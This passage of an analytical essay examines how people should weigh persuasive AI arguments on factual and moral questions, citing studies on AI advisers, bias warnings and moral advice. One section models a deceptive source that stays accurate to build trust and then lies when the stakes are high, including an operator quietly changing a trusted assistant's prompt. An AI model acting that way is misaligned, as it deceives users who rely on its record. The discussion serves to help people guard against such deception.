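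The 67% who gave up a right answer after talking to a previously reliable adviser were responding reasonably to its record, even though they had been about 95% confident. A side factor of 5 should only have reduced 95% to 79%, but across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who knew this about herself would have started at 55%, and the same factor would have taken her to 20%. Switching misled people because the researchers had arranged for the adviser's next answer to be false.

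People without feedback did notice some falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the AI accepted its true answers 81% of the time and its false ones 48%. Yet they didn't become warier of the AI after resisting its false answers. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

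The models were only somewhat more persuasive when they argued for true answers. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations in which an AI disagreed with the participant, leaving out those where its record would have distorted the comparison. People accepted 81% of its true answers and 71% of its false ones, a ratio of 1.14. In the last conversations alone, the figures were 81% and 78%. Human advisers in the fourth experiment persuaded people of 65% of true answers and 33% of false ones, a ratio of 2, so their success was better evidence that an answer was true. The researchers also warn that an AI's true answers were usually the ones it would have given if asked neutrally, so it may just argue better for its own opinions.

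A listener who wants to learn from a model's track record therefore has to compile it herself. She can ask the model questions she already knows the answers to, or write down its predictions and check them later. The questions need to be about as hard as the one she cares about, and she shouldn't reveal which answer she expects.

### A good record as preparation for a lie

A source that wants to deceive a listener has a reason to be accurate first. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who doesn't know whether her source is a friend or an enemy. The enemy may tell the truth for a long time to build trust, then lie when enough is at stake.

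Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that a source is a friend who always tells the truth, a 30% chance that it is guessing, and a 10% chance that it is an enemy who will lie only on the one question that matters. Before she has seen any answers, learning which side the source takes on that question would multiply her odds for that side by a factor of 3. The source then gets ten small questions right. This almost rules out a guesser, who would do so about once in 1,024 attempts, but it doesn't help her tell a friend from an enemy. The probability of a friend rises from 60% to 86%, and that of an enemy from 10% to 14%. The factor doubles to 6, and a thousand more correct answers would not raise it further.

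This can happen even if the AI model has no long-term plan. An operator can run an honest assistant for a year and then change its system prompt, and users will carry their trust over to what is in effect a different source. Jones and colleagues did much the same when they switched the side of an adviser with a perfect record.

The listener has some protection if the source can't tell which questions she can check or which matter most to her, because it then risks being caught whenever it lies. But on questions that nobody can ever check, a source can lie without damaging its record, and a perfect record on other questions doesn't show that it tells the truth on these.

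### Warning people about bias

A listener who has no track record to consult may still have been warned that the source is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested such warnings on 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists about a policy question, such as whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

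Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). A general warning that AI systems may be biased had no detectable effect.

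ChatGPT always argued for the economists' consensus, so the experiment can't show whether people would have discounted false claims more than true ones. If the consensus is right, the warning made people less likely to correct a mistake. A warning that weakened true and false arguments equally would make listeners harder to persuade but no better at telling which were true.

Some evidence suggests that people applied the discount crudely. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and ChatGPT then argues against rent control. The argument goes against its supposed bias, so the warning gives him no reason to discount it, just as the insurer's customer had no reason to discount advice against buying cover. Yet the warnings still reduced persuasion when the researchers took into account whether a misconception matched the position of the participant's party.

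The warnings were true but selective. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only real facts and photographs, but they told Republicans about Altman's donations to Democrats and told Democrats about his donation to President Trump's inaugural fund. They could make a factual case that the same chatbot was biased in either direction, so a listener who hears only one case has learned little about which way the chatbot is biased.

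The strongest warning led people to write more and argue back more, which might help them against a source defending a falsehood. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, models defending a false answer conceded 11% of the time to people who had disagreed with them from the start, compared with 2.6% to people who had agreed. Nobody has yet tested whether a warning about bias would lead to more of these concessions.

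## Moral conclusions and the cost of ignoring arguments

No experiment can show whether people have a duty to reduce the suffering of wild insects. An AI system can argue either side, and a listener who accepts the wrong one may never find out.

Someone might argue for a duty to prevent insect suffering as follows. Many insects can suffer, and most of them die soon after hatching, often painfully. People could prevent some of this suffering without causing worse harm elsewhere. Equal amounts of suffering are equally bad, whoever feels them, and anyone who can prevent a lot of suffering with little sacrifice ought to do so. An opponent might reply that insects can react to injury without feeling anything, that interfering with nature usually has effects nobody foresaw, and that people are responsible for the harm they cause but not for what happens in the wild.

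### Factual and evaluative premises

Both cases mix factual premises, about how the world is, with evaluative ones, about what is good, bad or required. For example, whether insects can feel pain is a factual question, though a hard one, and whether their pain matters as much as a person's is an evaluative one. The safeguards from the earlier sections work much better on the factual premises.

A listener can look up how many of a species' eggs survive to adulthood and look for experiments on whether insects will give up food to avoid injury, although such behaviour is only indirect evidence of feeling. He can't look up whether an insect's pain matters as much as his own, but he can check whether that claim fits his other beliefs. If equal amounts of suffering are equally bad, and amounts add up, then the slight discomfort of enough insects is worse than the torture of one child. If he finds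 that incredible, he has learned that his beliefs conflict, but he still has to decide which one to give up.

An opponent can expose a hidden evaluative premise or think of an awkward example. But researchers used questions with known answers to find that debate modestly helped people on factual questions, and disputed moral questions have no agreed answers. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether debate favours the true moral principle or merely the one that is easiest to defend in a few hundred words.

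The side a model takes when asked neutrally has a similar problem. On evaluative questions, it may reflect little more than which opinions were common in the training text and which the developer encouraged.

It is also hard to compile a track record for a model's moral conclusions. Some moral questions are settled, such as whether slavery was wrong, but the accepted answers are already in the model's training data. The listener could count how often the model's answers match his firmest moral judgements. He would learn how closely the answers fit his values, but not whether his values are right.

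Suppose he thinks the factual premises of the case for the duty have a 30% chance of all being true, the evaluative premises have a 40% chance, and the two sets are independent. The probability that every premise is true is then 12%. If a year of research raises the figure for the factual premises to 90%, that probability rises to 36%. More research on insects could not raise it above 40%, so the argument's force depends heavily on the evaluative premises, where he has the least protection against a persuasive source.

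### What it would mean for a moral claim to be true

A *moral realist* believes that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's opinion. For a realist, the case factor means the same for a moral claim as for a claim about a forged map. The museum's curator could in principle estimate it for maps by counting, but the realist cannot do the same for disputed moral claims because there is no independent way to tell which are true.

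Many realists also think that basic moral principles, like the truths of mathematics, could not have been otherwise. On that view, it is unclear what the case would have been like if the principle were false. Garber's method helps by letting the listener treat the principle as a sentence that, as far as he knows, may be true or false. He can then ask how often a source like this one would persuade him of false principles that seemed equally plausible beforehand.

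Someone who is not a moral realist may ask only what he would endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking for as long as he liked. A moral claim then becomes partly a prediction about himself, which he can test by waiting a month, reading the best opposing case and seeing whether he still agrees. Suppose 80% of the moral views he kept had seemed compelling at first, compared with 60% of those he dropped. A compelling first impression then has a likelihood ratio of 80/60, or about 1.3, as evidence that he will keep the view.

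But this test assumes that his reflection has a definite result. Karpathy ended up believing whichever case he had read last. If a listener's considered opinion also depends on the order in which he hears the arguments, there may be no single view he would endorse. A source that talks to him throughout the month can also help bring about the opinion it predicted, so he would learn more by doing some of his thinking without it.

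### Choosing methods that work on questions with known answers

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes Carl Shulman's plan for getting trustworthy answers to questions that nobody can verify. Developers would train several superintelligent AI systems, each with its own *epistemic constitution*, meaning a general approach to forming beliefs. One system might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general theories. People would test the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where they can eventually check the answers. They would then ask the most successful systems about ethics and philosophy.

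The plan assumes that the methods that work best on verifiable questions also work best on unverifiable ones. Bentham's Bulldog supports this with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction rather than skill at philosophy, but it produced a general ability to reason that people now use to answer some philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

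The post also raises the main objections. Success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, and ethics may have no comparable data. Careful reasoning may only make a system's beliefs consistent, so a system that starts with mistaken moral intuitions may end up with a consistent but mistaken morality. Bentham's Bulldog replies that superintelligent systems would probably lack some common human biases, such as our failure to grasp the scale of a problem we can't picture. That would help them grasp how many insects there are, but it would not settle how much each one matters.

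The tests also can't show which of two methods to trust on ethics if both do equally well on verifiable questions. Suppose a method has passed every test, and the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that its success carries over to moral questions. If it does, the method gets 90% of them right, and if not, it gets 50% right. He should therefore expect it to be right 70% of the time. If it is equally reliable on true and false claims, its answer has a side factor of 70/30, or about 2.3, instead of the 9 it would have if he were sure that success carried over. A thousand more correct forecasts would leave the factor at about 2.3, because they are almost no evidence that forecasting skill carries over to ethics.

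Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truth is just what people would endorse under ideal conditions, AI systems should find it easier to discover, because people could verify predictions about what they would come to value. The systems would then only have to transfer their skill from predicting some human judgements to predicting others, which is a much smaller step. But nobody can verify whether moral truth consists in such judgements.

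Another proposal in the post is to have human philosophers reward AI systems for reasoning well, whatever they conclude, and then have the best systems grade the next generation. This works only if the graders can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Even if they can, the process may not lead to one answer, since an ideal follower of Kant might reason just as well as an ideal utilitarian.

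Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting answers that several approaches agree on. But he also expects AI systems to pick up many human intuitions from their training text, so the systems may all agree about insects because they absorbed the same human opinion.

### Errors that no outcome would reveal

Even an honest source can cause a lasting moral mistake. Suppose a developer tries to make a well-meaning AI better at philosophy by training it on professional philosophers' ratings of its arguments. This rewards arguments that the philosophers find convincing, including unsound ones whose flaws they miss. The developer could penalise the AI whenever it gets a high rating for an argument that someone can prove wrong. That might discourage persuasive errors in logic or mathematics, but it would catch few such errors in ethics.

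Suppose the AI is sincere but wrong, and persuades people that most insect lives are not worth living and that they should reduce insect populations as far as they safely can. Engineers may discover a mistake in a bridge design when the bridge falls down. But people who have accepted the AI's principle will judge the results by that principle, so they may regard each vanished population as a success. They may also be unable to bring back the species they have lost.

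An agreed account of what makes philosophical reasoning good would help people catch such errors. Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a correct proof, even when they disagree about what numbers are, which is why programs can check proofs. Philosophers have no comparable standard. If they had one, an AI could use it to find mistakes in its own arguments and in those of the people it advised.

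People might well reject such a standard. Many would probably judge it by whether it contradicted beliefs they already held, and a source persuasive enough to talk them out of this could probably also persuade them to accept a false standard. There may also be no good standard. But a standard might be attractive in itself and conflict with people's cherished beliefs only after they had used it long enough to have reason to trust it.

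### Moral advice with good, absurd or no reasons

If people judged moral arguments carefully, a source would at least need good reasons to persuade them. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether a source needs good reasons, using everyday dilemmas between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online.

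GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side of each dilemma. In the first study, 189 people read its advice on six dilemmas, and those who read the selfish advice gave more selfish answers. It made no detectable difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy.

In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice on other problems. It gave some of them absurd answers, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. These people rated the chatbot as much less trustworthy, but its later moral advice influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had received good answers. But in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people relied less on an AI with a bad record if they had seen the correct answers. People may find it easier to hold a bad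 record against an adviser on questions with known answers than on a moral dilemma.

In the third study, 663 people read selfish advice with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. People given no reasons read only a recommendation to sell the laptop for more money and a restatement of the dilemma. One of the absurd reasons was that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. Participants answered on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic) before and after reading the advice.

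Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish answer. Advice with good reasons moved them about 10 points, judging by the reported averages, but the difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation suggests that the true advantage of good reasons could be anywhere from −1 to 7 points. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, though the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

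Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it seems good enough and has no obvious warning signs. If so, a source only has to avoid absurdity, which a language model can easily do for either side. An onlooker can then learn almost nothing about the quality of the reasons from the listener's agreement, and perhaps nothing about which side is right. The researchers had chosen the side in advance, so people who followed advice given without reasons changed their answers on no evidence.

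The third study used only two of the dilemmas. The dilemmas were also ordinary and low in stakes, so people might think harder about a duty that would change their lives. But the researchers report that Krügel and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a dilemma about sacrificing someone, where adding a justification also made no difference.

### Dismissing arguments without finding the flaw

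If listeners follow moral advice this easily, they might do better to ignore arguments they can't evaluate. Alexander limited that policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a policy that also covers some ordinary controversies. His summary, *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), sets out the argument in three steps.

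Fantl starts by claiming that a person can know something controversial even when he faces a seemingly compelling argument against it that he can't fault. For instance, someone can know that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy. Fantl's second premise is that people should act on what they know. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it. His third is that knowing an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion. It follows that someone who knows a conclusion is false should sometimes disregard an argument for it, even if he has no idea where the argument goes wrong.

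Fantl also thinks that amateurs can be safer from misleading arguments than experts. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a seemingly flawless argument is weaker evidence if the listener expected to meet one anyway. Suppose an amateur fails to refute skilled arguments against his false beliefs 95% of the time and against his true ones 90% of the time. For an expert, the figures might be 80% and 10%. If both start 95% confident in a belief and can't refute an argument against it, the amateur should still be just under 95% confident, but the expert's confidence should fall to 70%.

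The review objects that not knowing a subject also weakens the amateur's reasons for his original belief. He could have missed a flaw in the argument for climate science as easily as in an argument against it. His confidence makes sense mainly because he knows what most experts think. The review also describes a hypothetical expert who changes her mind after reading the argument, and an amateur who knows this but keeps his original belief. He should count her change of mind as further evidence, which may well be stronger for him than the argument was.

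These objections matter more for ethics, because there is often no expert consensus to rely on. Fantl's policy still seems right for a clever defence of torturing people for fun, since the listener knows that this is wrong. It does not help someone who is thinking about wild insects for the first time, because he doesn't yet know whether he has a duty to them. Fantl accepts that his advice is complete only for people who can tell whether they know that an argument is misleading, and that his book says little about how to tell. Finding a moral claim obvious is an uncertain guide to whether it is true, since many people once found it obvious that women should not vote.

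### What widespread discounting would cost

New information can undermine a person's reasons for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. Philosophers call this *undercutting defeat*. For example, someone who inferred rain from a wet pavement would have less reason to think it had rained if she learned that cleaners hosed down the street every morning.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) argues that arguments in general could become weaker evidence for their conclusions if AI becomes far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful. Suppose a listener finds human-written arguments compelling 60% of the time when their conclusions are true and 20% of the time when they are false, a ratio of 3. Then suppose half of the arguments he hears start coming from an AI system that persuades him 95% of the time, whether its conclusions are true or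 false. If he can't tell who wrote an argument, he will find 77.5% of those for true conclusions compelling and 57.5% of those for false ones. The ratio falls to 1.35, even for an argument that a careful person wrote.

That calculation applies only to arguments of unknown origin, so reliable labels would restore the ratio of 3 for human-written ones. But the paper also predicts that persuasive AI will encourage motivated reasoning, in which people seek support for what they already want to believe. Someone who would rather not worry about insects can ask an AI for an excellent argument for ignoring them, and may accept it even if it is labeled as AI-written.

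Experts could lose more than other people, because an expert who finds an argument in her field convincing now has fairly good evidence that it is right. This lets researchers take up strange new ideas before they are generally accepted. If AI systems could convince experts of almost anything, experts might have to become as cautious as Alexander is about ancient history. They would then change their minds less often, and research could slow down.

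One reply is that it would no longer matter whether experts kept up with an AI that could persuade them all, because it would know more than they did. This assumes that expertise and persuasiveness grow together. Bentham's Bulldog judges current models' answers to philosophical questions to be somewhat worse than those of doctoral students, yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that current models can already out-persuade champion debaters on policy questions. Even if AI systems became better philosophers than humans, people would still have to decide which of the systems' conclusions to accept.

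McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, compares AI systems to the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument and rhetoric for money. ChatGPT will argue on request that eating meat is wrong, that it is morally unproblematic or that it is right. McKenna doesn't think it is generally irrational to be persuaded by such arguments, since people also lie and make mistakes. He worries more that the few companies able to build leading models could dominate what he calls the marketplace of arguments. People can't think of every relevant argument themselves, so they depend on others to supply a fair sample. A company that can produce huge numbers of arguments could distort that sample, even if it promoted only conclusions it believed.

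McKenna assumed that AI was about as persuasive as people, so Hackenburg and colleagues' later finding strengthens his concern. *Believe Me*, a newsletter article about that finding, notes that the consequences depend on who controls the technology. Even a listener who discounts every argument correctly is exposed to this control. He may believe nothing false about insects and still never consider them, because nobody showed him an argument that mentioned them.

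### Refusing to believe and refusing to investigate

When the likelihood ratio is 1, the listener should leave his probability unchanged. Whether he should still investigate further depends on what is at stake, how probable he already thought the claim, how much time or money an investigation would take, and how much it would reveal.

Suppose a charitable foundation values ending the insect suffering caused by a pesticide at £500,000. It reads an AI-written case that the pesticide kills insects slowly and painfully, and that replacing it would cost £100,000. The foundation can't find a flaw, but it knows that the AI would have produced an equally compelling case even if the pesticide didn't cause this suffering. It therefore keeps its prior of 10% that the pesticide does. At that probability, replacing the pesticide has an expected benefit of £50,000, half the cost.

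Suppose a £10,000 study would reliably show whether the claim is true. There is a 10% chance that the study would confirm it, and the foundation would then gain £400,000 by replacing the pesticide. The expected gain is £40,000, or £30,000 after paying for the study, so the foundation should pay for the study even though it should not believe the case. If its prior had been 1%, the expected gain would have been £4,000, which is less than the study costs.

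The study would have been just as worthwhile before the foundation read the case, which only alerted it to the question. An argument can therefore be useful without being evidence for its conclusion. A listener who ignores every argument with a ratio of 1 loses these suggestions, including some he might never have thought of himself.

Fantl's position allows that someone can investigate an argument while refusing to change her mind because of it. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne suggested to him that someone might be open-minded simply by being willing to keep thinking about an argument, without having decided whether she would lower her confidence if she found no flaw. Fantl replied that a person who says he would "have to see" whether to rob a bank is willing to rob it. He also pointed out that someone could spend a lifetime studying Zeno's arguments that nothing moves without ever doubting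 that things do.

Fantl thinks that people should sometimes not engage with an argument if they know that it is misleading and engaging would do no good. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this encourages people to gain knowledge and then hide from anything that might threaten it. For example, someone who knows that George Washington was the first American president would have a reason to change the channel if a programme announced that historians were about to dispute this. If the historians would do so only because they had found something, their testimony would have a likelihood ratio well above 1, and the viewer would be avoiding real evidence.

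An evaluative premise is harder to investigate, because the foundation cannot find out whether it cares too much or too little about insects by funding a £10,000 study. Its staff can still work out what the principle implies in other cases, read the principle's critics, and discuss it with people who reached their views without the same AI system. They may find a contradiction or an overlooked consideration. Asking the original source for more arguments would be less useful, because it could supply them for either side.

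A listener also has to investigate some arguments to learn how far to discount the rest, because he can't tell whether a source persuades him equally well of true and false conclusions without checking some of them. If he stops checking because he believes it does, he won't notice when a better source, or a better understanding of the subject, makes him more likely to be persuaded of true conclusions than false ones.

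He can't investigate every claim of a moral emergency, because a language model can produce them faster than he can read them. He should choose among them by his own estimate of the stakes and of what he could find out, because a source can argue as movingly for suffering bacteria as for suffering insects, and can cite a larger number of victims.
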